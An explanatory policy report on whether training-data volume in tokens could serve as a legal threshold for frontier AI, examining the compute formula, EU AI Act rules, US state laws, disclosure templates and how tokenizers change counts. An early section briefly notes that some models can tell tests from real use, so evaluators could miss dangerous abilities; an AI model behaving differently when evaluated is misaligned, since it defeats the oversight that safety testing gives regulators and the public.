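# Can training data volume serve as a regulatory proxy for the risks of frontier AI models?

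## What would it mean to regulate by data volume?

Regulating by data volume would mean placing legal duties on developers who train an artificial intelligence (AI) model on more than a set amount of data. For language models, this amount is usually measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and recent training sets contain tens of trillions of them. Several governments have already placed extra duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers may have to test for dangerous abilities, for example, or report serious incidents. Most of these laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to determine which models they cover. A law based on data volume would instead cover models trained on more than, say, 15 trillion tokens. The EU AI Act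 already lists the size of the data set among its criteria for designating a model.

### Why regulators use triggers and proxies

Legal duties cost money to meet and enforce, so legislators try to match them to the danger, usually with a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity receives closer scrutiny. For example, US law treats banks with $250 billion or more in assets as "systemically important" and subjects them to stricter supervision. It also limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million.

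The limit on lead in toys applies to the hazard itself, because a laboratory can measure the lead. Bank assets are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. A bank's assets appear on its balance sheet, but nobody can directly observe the chance that it will bring down other banks. Frontier AI is more like the banks than the toys, because its risks are also hard to measure directly.

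The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Some models can now distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because, even with full access to their own systems, they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Estimating risk directly is also hard. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that the technology has little historical record and a very large number of ways to go wrong, so estimators must rely on risk models and expert judgment.

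Using a proxy has drawbacks. Most risks increase gradually, but a threshold only separates models into those above it and those below it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also warns that thresholds favor what regulators can measure, even where that misses part of the risk. Thresholds have still become the standard way to set the scope of AI policy, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), although researchers disagree about whether compute is the right quantity to use.

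### Tokens, parameters and compute

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training, software splits the training text into tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used about 16.2 billion words of web text, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) reports a pretraining corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, roughly half of it general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent computer code and 8 percent multilingual text. In post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, Meta taught the models to follow instructions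 and use tools, improved their coding and reasoning, and built in safety measures.

Training compute is the total number of operations that the computers carry out along the way, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a total and not a speed: *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has traveled. A short formula ties it to data volume:

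C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens seen, counting repeats. Kaplan and colleagues derive the formula. To process one token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter, or about 2N per token. The training algorithm then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token.

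The formula is approximate because it leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) gives 9.46 × 10^23 FLOP for Meta's 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly a third more than 6ND yields. Errors of this size matter little when comparing quantities that differ by factors of ten or a hundred. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, N must count only that fraction.

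Two models trained on the same amount of data can differ fiftyfold in compute. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. With 405 billion parameters, it takes about 3.6 × 10^25. Both models exist, though Meta trained the larger one on slightly more data, 15.6 trillion tokens, and reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the formula. The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls between the two models, but a token threshold could separate them only if it were set between 15 and 15.6 trillion.

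The two models differ widely in ability. After post-training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 32.8 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the 405-billion-parameter model scored 51.1 percent. On the MATH benchmark, they scored 51.9 and 73.8 percent. Meta used the larger model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, so these gaps may understate the effect of size alone.

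Data volume can also rank models in the wrong order. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists three small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, each trained on 36 trillion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens seen | Compute by 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
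| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

A threshold of 20 trillion tokens would cover the smallest model in the table but not the largest, which took about a hundred times as much compute to train.

### From training input to risk

Regulators care about tokens or FLOP only because of a chain of correlations. Heim and Koessler argue that more compute tends to mean lower loss (how badly a model predicts unseen text), lower loss tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and they conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". Data volume, like compute, would be at the start of this chain.

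Each imperfect link weakens the connection between the training input and the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the three links form a linear chain in which each step depends only on the one before it, and that each link has a correlation of 0.8. The correlation between the training input and the risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as data volume grows, provided the model is large enough to use the data. If the number of parameters stays fixed, additional data reduces loss by less and less. Quality also matters, since a large volume of poor text is not necessarily better than a smaller volume of good text.

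Capability can stay flat as loss falls, or rise without any further fall in loss. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and then, at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, performance jumped well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* responds that all-or-nothing measures are often the meaningful ones, because what matters in arithmetic is whether the answer is right. Capability can also rise after pretraining has ended. The same article cites estimates that many post-training methods improve capability as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and a few as much as a more than twentyfold increase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent progress increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time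 of use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission that Heim co-wrote, concludes that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. A count of pretraining tokens would miss the gains from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

The risk from a model depends not only on its capability but also on who can get hold of it, what they intend, and how well society can defend itself. If a company publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, instead of offering the model through a service it monitors, users can remove the safeguards more easily and the company cannot recall the model. The risk therefore differs even though the token count is the same. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe capability as an imperfect proxy for risk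 and compute as a more distant one. Data volume is only one of the two factors in the formula for compute above.

### Six tests of a trigger

A crude proxy can still be useful if it triggers only a light duty. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as an initial filter to identify models for closer examination, which would then determine whether heavier requirements apply. They list six features that make a quantity suitable for this purpose. The table turns these features into questions for judging data volume, and its right-hand column gives Heim and Koessler's own provisional rating of the "amount and quality of training data".

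| Test | Question | Rating of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Do models above the line tend to pose more risk than models below it? | Medium |
| Can be measured | Is the number cheap to obtain and free of ambiguity? | Medium |
| Known before training | Can the developer tell in advance whether the duty will apply? | Yes |
| Can be checked from outside | Can someone other than the developer confirm the number? | Medium to high |
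| Hard to game | Does lowering the number also lower the model's capability? | Medium to high |
| Spares small developers | Does the number rise with the cost of training? | Medium to high |

Other work supports Heim and Koessler's choice of properties, though their list may favor compute because they drew it up while arguing for compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* uses a similar set, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* singles out measurability, outside verification and the time at which a quantity becomes known. Timing matters because some duties are useless if they come late. A developer cannot guard a model against theft during training if it learns of that duty only after release.

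The ratings call for more caution because they cover data quality as well as amount, and quality has no standard measure. A token count alone would probably do better than "medium" on measurement and worse on tracking risk. Heim and Koessler also assume that everything else stays fixed when they discuss each quantity, and the two Llama models show how much can change when the number of parameters differs.

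A data threshold is easier to game than the table suggests, for the same reason. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that C = 6ND implies a direct trade-off between parameters and tokens. If the threshold were 12 trillion tokens, a developer could replace a run of 405 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens with one of about 608 billion parameters on 10 trillion. The new run would use the same compute, but the law would not cover the model. That model would cost more to run and might perform somewhat differently, but it would hardly be less capable.

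The rating for small developers also looks generous. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost roughly $7 million, counting only the final training run. A token trigger would treat the developers of the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter models alike because both models use 15 trillion tokens, even though at that rate the smaller would cost about half a million dollars to train and the larger about $25 million.

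The sources disagree about how well outsiders can check the volume of training data. The table rates this "medium to high", but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that the size of the training data "may be entirely unobservable" because outsiders have no access to the data. It also points to an earlier AI law in New York, under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered and many concluded that they had nothing to report.

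### The first-glance case for data volume

Despite these doubts, data volume seems a natural thing to measure, because a model learns its abilities from data instead of having programmers write them in by hand, as they did with older software. A model trained on very little text will not have much to draw on. When Meta moved from Llama 2 to Llama 3, it increased the pretraining corpus from 1.8 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion, and it credited the improvement mainly to better and more varied data, along with the greater scale of training.

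Developers also decide early how much data to use. They have to collect the text, clean it and split it into tokens before they can train on it, and Meta trained a series of small models to choose the data mixture for the large one. The standard way to forecast training compute uses the planned amount of data, so a developer who can tell a regulator the expected compute must already have an expected token count. The regulator could ask for that count before the main training run begins.

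A token count also does not depend on the hardware or on how many of a model's parameters are active at once. Calculating compute from the hardware requires knowing how many chips ran, for how long, and how close they came to their top speed. A new kind of chip or number format can also raise questions about what counts as an operation.

But that independence also makes data volume harder to verify than computation. Developers often rent the machines for large training runs, and a cloud provider can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or the data. A token count leaves no comparable record with a third party. The regulator would have to trust the developer's reported count or gain access to the training data, which companies guard closely.

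## Where does data volume appear in existing law?

Existing laws on frontier AI mention training data mainly to describe the kind of model they cover, and they base their numerical thresholds on training compute. The EU AI Act comes closest to a data trigger. It lists the size of the data set among the criteria for placing a model under stricter rules, but it sets no threshold for that size. US laws refer to "broad" data, which describes variety rather than volume.

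### The EU definition of a general-purpose model

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models in two tiers. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), all developers must document their models, adopt copyright policies and publish summaries of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

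Article 3(63), which the European Commission quotes in its answers to common questions, defines a general-purpose model. The definition covers any model that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, "including where" the model is "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means learning from the data without human labels, for instance by predicting the next token. The words "including where" make training on a large amount of data only an example, so a model that became equally general from little data would still qualify.

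Data has a slightly firmer role in Recital 98. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but create no duties. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters that is trained on "a large amount of data" should count as having significant generality, but the recital doesn't specify how much data is large.

The Commission filled the gap with compute. Its guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission explains that this is the typical compute for training a model with one billion parameters on a large data set. The formula C ≈ 6ND then gives the size of a "large" data set:

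D ≈ 10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13, or about 17 trillion tokens

This figure is calculated from two round numbers and has no legal force. It would also make a poor threshold, because Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, would fall below it despite using about 380 times the compute in the guidelines. Even the compute figure is only indicative. A model above it may not be general enough to qualify, and a model below it may be.

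The Commission also uses compute to decide whether a company that modifies another's model takes on the legal duties of a developer. The company generally does if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. The test does not depend on the amount of data added.

### Three routes to "systemic risk"

The stricter tier applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, provides three ways for a model to enter it:

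- **Tested capability.** Benchmarks or other technical tools show that the model has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- **Commission decision.** The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises it.
- **Presumption.** Training used more than 10^25 FLOP, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

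Only the presumption has a numerical threshold, and it is the easiest of the three for a developer to apply in advance. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before a large pretraining run begins. Article 52 of the European Commission's text gives them two weeks to notify the Commission once a model crosses the threshold or they learn that it will. They can then argue that the model does not present systemic risk. Developers of models below the threshold do not have to notify anyone unless the Commission designates their model.

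Data volume affects the presumption indirectly, through the calculation of compute. The Commission lets developers calculate compute from either their hardware or the model's architecture. The architecture-based method requires a token count, as in 6ND, so a developer may need to know its token count to comply, but that count alone does not determine whether the presumption applies. The rules also cover compute spent on generating synthetic data, if that data is not public.

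Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, states that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A token threshold would be unlikely to meet that standard because token counts can rank models in the wrong order.

### A criterion without a number

When the Commission designates a model by decision, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. There are seven:

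1. the number of parameters
2. the quality or size of the data set, "for example measured through tokens"
3. the training compute, or related quantities such as cost, time or energy use
4. the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
5. benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including autonomy and access to tools
6. the model's reach in the EU market
7. the number of registered end-users

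Market reach is the only criterion with a numerical threshold. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Data has no such threshold, so no quantity of tokens can trigger a designation by itself. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, and the annex does not assign them weights.

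The phrase "quality or size" also combines two properties that can change in opposite directions. A developer who removes repetitive or badly written text gets a smaller data set of higher quality, and the annex provides no way to compare it with a larger, messier one. The words "for example" leave the unit open, so the Commission could count documents or hours of video instead of tokens.

Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama 3 405B, but used only about a sixth of the compute needed for the presumption. Under the criterion, the Commission could cite the size of the data set as a reason to designate the model. The low parameter count and compute would weigh against designation, and the decision would probably depend on test results.

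The Commission could make the data criterion more specific without a new law. Article 52 allows it to amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating the criteria" through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under powers granted by the EU's legislators. That wording might permit a token figure similar to the one for business users, though the Commission would still have to decide on each model individually. Article 51 also requires the Commission to adjust the 10^25 threshold when advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary.

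The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing, reports that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. A draft that the member states' ambassadors endorsed on February 2, 2024 already contained the recital about a billion parameters and a large amount of data, in almost its final wording. It is unclear who proposed the token criterion or why the negotiators gave it no number. According to Recital 111, individual designations are meant to complement the threshold by catching equivalent models that it misses.

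There is no public sign that the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII. It gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only on August 2, 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests three weeks later. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents. It asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the companies' safety practices. The scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation, met in person for the first time on November 23, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

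The compute threshold has not changed either. EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package, but the consolidated text of July 27 keeps the 10^25 figure. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a future designation should appear there.

### What developers must disclose about data volume

The AI Act requires developers to report how much data they use. Annex XI, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces, lists "the number of data points, their scope and main characteristics" among the contents of the technical documentation that developers must keep. In the *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, developers enter separate figures for the size of their training, testing and validation data and define the unit they used.

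Others receive different amounts of this information depending on who they are. The table shows what each group would learn about the two Llama 3 models, whose pretraining sets contained 15 and 15.6 trillion tokens.

| Recipient | Precision | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | At least two significant figures | 1.5 × 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^13 |
| National authorities | At least one significant figure | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^13 |
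| Companies that build on the model | No figure required | None | None |
| The public | One of three bands | More than 10 trillion | More than 10 trillion |

The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the code, specifies that authorities get the data volume figure only when the AI Office requests it, and that they must keep it confidential. Under the European Commission's text of Annex XII, companies that build products on a model learn the type and origin of its training data but not the quantity.

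The documentation measures also exempt models under a qualifying free and open-source license, unless those models have systemic risk. The Commission might want a token count to decide whether a small, heavily trained open model has systemic risk, but it would have to ask for the count specifically or rely on what the developer has made public.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the template developers use to publicly disclose information about their training data. They must complete it for every general-purpose model on the EU market, including open-source ones, and choose one of three size bands for each type of data. Fines for failing to comply can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

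| Type of data | Unit | Where the middle band starts | Where the highest band starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Tokens | 1 billion | 10 trillion |
| Images | Number of images | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Audio or video | Hours | 10,000 | 1 million |

The bands are too wide to rank modern language models. The middle band for text spans a factor of 10,000. It would hold both the 22.9 billion tokens that Kaplan and colleagues prepared in 2020 and a 9-trillion-token data set, which is nearly four hundred times as large. The highest band would include all four models in the earlier comparison of Qwen3 and Llama 3, from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. A regulator could use that band to tell that a developer used a very large text corpus, but not to enforce a threshold of 15 or 20 trillion tokens.

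The template leaves further room for variation. Developers estimate the size of their data after processing it and before training begins. They may leave out data sets that change over time and report text in a unit other than tokens. When a company modifies an existing model and becomes legally responsible for the result, its summary covers only the data it added. A powerful model modified with a small amount of data could therefore appear in the lowest band.

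In slides from January 2025, the Commission's AI Office (2025) initially proposed a field for the overall size of the text data as a "number of tokens or byte". The final notice, published in July, instead describes "three very broad ranges" and presents them as part of a balance between transparency and protecting trade secrets. The summaries mainly serve copyright holders and others who want to exercise legal rights over the data, and for that purpose the source of the text matters more than whether it contains 15 or 36 trillion tokens.

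The template does attach one duty to a quantity of data. Developers must name each "large" public data set they used, meaning any that exceeds 3 percent of all the public data of its type in the training set. A developer using 10 trillion tokens from public text data sets would have to name any that contributed more than 300 billion. The Commission also forbids developers to split a data set to stay under the limit. The limit is a relative measure of volume that determines what a developer must disclose, and it is unrelated to how dangerous the model is.

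For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched developers' websites, model repositories and technical reports in January 2026. They found four summaries, for models from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Bria AI, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The duty to publish a summary already applied to new models, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027. At least in early 2026, outsiders could not use these summaries to learn even the size band of the training data for most leading models.

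### Data and compute in US definitions

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's token criterion. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined the models it covered in two ways. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, sets out both. The general definition described a model "trained on broad data" with at least tens of billions of parameters and a high level of performance, or the potential for it, at tasks that pose serious risks to security or public health. The other definition, which applied to reporting requirements until officials wrote a more detailed one, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

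The paper also considers data volume as part of a legal definition. It describes data set size as an objective measure that correlates with capability and that others can verify. This assessment is more optimistic than the one in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. But the paper also reports that many consider compute the best technical measure, because it correlates most closely with performance and is difficult to manipulate. The paper argues that data volume can still be useful as a partly redundant backup measure.

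California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "large frontier developer" in three steps. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on "a broad data set", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through rewards. A company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

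The law can therefore apply only to a model trained on broad data, whatever the size of the data set. A model trained on 50 trillion tokens of only weather records would probably fail the first step, while a model trained on one trillion tokens of varied web text could pass it. The second model would still need enough compute to count as a frontier model.

California requires frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new model, with details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and maintain a public safety framework. None of these provisions requires developers to disclose how much data they used, which California would need to know to test a data threshold against its existing threshold.

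Other US legislation has moved toward California's wording. New York's RAISE Act originally included a minimum compute cost of $100 million and covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions in favor of California's language. The distillation clause was probably the closest New York came to regulating training data, though it concerned the data's source, not its volume.

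AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law on frontier AI. The Center for Data Innovation finds that California's definition matches those in the Illinois law, SB 315, and in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the US House of Representatives. The Center sees no strong technical basis for the current definitions. It wants Congress to replace them with one based on dangerous capabilities and does not suggest adding data volume.

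| Law or proposal | How data enters | Main numerical line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | "Large amount of data", as an example | 10^23 FLOP, indicative |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Quality or size, one of seven criteria | 10^25 FLOP, open to rebuttal |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | "Broad data" | 10^26 operations |
| California SB 53 | "Broad data set" | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the strictest duties |
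| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Follows California | Follows California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Follows California | Follows California |
| Great American AI Act, draft | Follows California | Follows California |

None of these measures uses the volume of training data alone to decide which models face safety duties.

### California's review of its definitions

California could still change its approach, because SB 53 requires an annual review of the definitions. The California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. It accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. The statute requires it to take five factors into account:

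1. similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules
2. input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government
3. whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them
4. how simple it is to determine who is covered
5. whether someone other than the developer can verify the result

A token threshold would do best on the third factor, since developers plan their data before they train. It would offer the simplicity of a single number, but only after the law specified how to count tokens. It would do badly on external verification, because no third party holds a record of the count. There are also no existing token thresholds for California to match. If a federal law defined frontier models, the department would have to align its recommendations with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. The current House draft uses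 compute.

The five factors do not directly address how well a measure predicts risk, but the statute separately requires the definition of "frontier model" to reflect the scientific literature and to apply to models at the frontier of AI development. A token threshold that covered small models and missed the largest ones would not meet that requirement.

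## How are training tokens counted, and can anyone check the count?

A count of training tokens depends on the software that splits the text into tokens and on which data the developer includes. Reasonable choices can change the count for a single training run by a factor of two or more. An auditor with access to the developer's files could check much of the count, but the public cannot, because most leading developers disclose only that they used more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

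### How a tokenizer splits text

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens from a fixed list, called its vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the two neighboring tokens that occur together most often in a sample of text.

Suppose the sample contains the word "data" four times, "date" three times and "rate" twice. The starting vocabulary is the five letters a, d, e, r and t, so the nine words come to 36 tokens.

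1. The pair a + t occurs nine times, more than any other. The method adds "at" to the vocabulary, and the sample shrinks to 27 tokens.
2. The most common pair is now d + at, with seven occurrences. Adding "dat" brings the sample down to 20 tokens.
3. Next comes dat + a, with four occurrences. Adding "data" leaves 16 tokens.

The developer chooses the vocabulary's size, and real vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A larger vocabulary generally gives a lower count for the same text, as it does here.

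The token count also depends on the sample used to build the vocabulary. With the vocabulary above, "data" is one token, but "trade" is five because it contains none of the joined pairs. Text in a language that was rare in the sample also breaks into small pieces, because it contains few of the joined pairs.

### The same text under different tokenizers

In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) ran the same 1,997 English news sentences through the tokenizers of seven widely used model families. Six produced between 52,000 and 54,000 tokens each. The tokenizer of recent Claude models, which Serval measured through Anthropic's token-counting service, produced 84,000. If the same ratio holds for other English text, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens by most developers' count would be nearly 16 trillion by Anthropic's.

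The differences between languages are larger. According to Serval, Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as English for the same content, a gap they named the "tokenization premium". Serval's newer measurements compare the original English news sentences with professional translations.

| Language | Lowest ratio to English | Highest ratio to English |
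|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.95 (DeepSeek) | 1.40 (Mistral) |
| French | 1.31 (Mistral) | 1.58 (Llama 3) |
| Hindi | 1.34 (Gemma 3) | 4.56 (Qwen3) |
| Khmer | 2.43 (Gemma 3) | 14.32 (Mistral) |

Part of the French premium comes from the translations, which have 18 percent more characters than the English. The rest comes from the tokenizers, which use 11 to 33 percent more tokens per character for French than for English. Serval built tokenizers that differed only in how much French their samples contained. Raising the French share from zero to a quarter cut the premium from about 82 percent to 17 percent.

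A developer could therefore lower its token count without removing any text. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, "measured with the Motif tokenizer", whose vocabulary includes tokens that span several words. Such tokens lower the count, and processing fewer tokens takes less computation. A developer might adopt them only to save computation and still drop below a legal threshold.

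Some models have no vocabulary of this kind. Google's ByT5, from 2021, processes text directly as bytes, the eight-bit units in which computers store it. The web text that Kaplan and colleagues used averaged about 4.2 bytes per token, so if a law counted each byte as a token, a byte-based model would cross a 10-trillion-token threshold with less than a quarter of the text that an ordinary model would need. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, from 2024, groups bytes into patches of varying length, so the law would also have to specify whether to count bytes or patches.

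### Images, audio, video and code

The EU's public template uses separate units for media other than text, so they don't have to be converted into text tokens. Any conversion would depend on how a particular model processes the material.

Many models cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 512 by 512 pixels gives 1,024 tokens. Doubling the image's width and height raises the count to 4,096. For video, the count also depends on how many frames per second the developer keeps.

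Speech can enter training as sound or as a transcript, and developers use both. If a model encodes sound at 25 tokens per second, an hour of speech comes to 90,000 tokens. A person speaking 150 words a minute says 9,000 words in that hour, and the transcript would be about 12,600 tokens at 1.4 tokens per word. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than a million hours of audio, "represented in part through transcripts". At these rates, a million hours could add from 12.6 billion to 90 billion tokens.

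Some developers combine different media in one total. Maynard notes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the technical report for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 gives about 15 trillion "mixed visual and text tokens". Readers cannot tell from that total whether the text alone exceeded 10 trillion tokens.

The ratio between two tokenizers' counts varies with the language of the text and differs between code and prose. Serval built a prototype tokenizer with the same vocabulary size as Mistral's. It needed 2.7 percent fewer tokens than Mistral's for a sample of Python code, 4.7 percent fewer for English news and 38 percent more for German news. A regulator would need to know the mix of languages and code in a corpus to convert one developer's count into another's.

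### Alternative units

A law could avoid the problem by measuring text in bytes. Anyone measuring the same files would get the same number, and a developer could not change it by choosing another tokenizer. The count would still be biased by language, because in UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese, Hindi or Khmer character usually takes three. But this bias is fixed and public, unlike the Khmer premium, which varies sixfold between tokenizers.

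The law would also have to specify which bytes to count. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) converts 8 trillion tokens into 32 terabytes by assuming that each token's identification number takes four bytes to store. These numbers take up about as much space as the text itself in English, but four times as much where a tokenizer splits text into single bytes. The EU template asks developers to rank websites by the "size of the content scraped", which could mean file size, token count or something else, as the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* points out.

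Padding a corpus with copies would add little to its compressed size, unlike its size in raw bytes, because compression programs replace repeated passages with short references. But the result depends on the program and its settings, and a program that searches only nearby text will miss a copy elsewhere in the corpus. Random characters hardly compress at all, so a page of them would count for more than a page of good prose. Neither compressed size nor raw bytes makes photographs comparable with text, because the size of an image file depends on its resolution and format.

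Alternatively, the law could name one public tokenizer and require every developer to count with it, whatever tokenizer the model uses. Developers could recount a random sample of the corpus and scale up the result. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives 17 trillion tokens for the Apertus 1.5 models and names the tokenizer used for the count, which shows that stating the method is easy. The European Commission's template allows developers to name their tokenizer but does not require it.

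A reference tokenizer would produce familiar numbers, but it would also write into law the extra tokens that one tokenizer needs for some languages, and it would become outdated as languages and code change. Bytes are simpler and probably the better unit for text alone. With either unit, a rule would still have to specify which text to count.

### What a legal definition must specify

Developers discard much of the text they collect, so a law must state at which point to measure it. The EU template uses the size of the processed data set, which may differ from the amount used in training because a developer may stop a run early or use some sources more often than others. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives the amount of data prepared for pretraining, about 19.7 trillion tokens.

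Repetition can make the number of tokens processed far larger than the number of unique tokens. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes small experiments in which models were trained on 60 million unique tokens until they had memorized the material. The models processed 39.3 billion tokens in total, equivalent to 655 passes through the data. Large pretraining runs repeat data far less, and models generally learn less from repeated text than from new text, but each pass uses as much computation as the first.

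The law must also specify which stages of training to include. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 8 trillion tokens in the first stage and another 3.2 trillion in later stages before post-training, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. Post-training used another 37.5 billion unique tokens. A 10-trillion-token threshold would cover SmolLM3 only if the count included the 3.2 trillion tokens from the later stages. Maynard lists SmolLM3 among the models whose developers chose the EU band for more than 10 trillion tokens.

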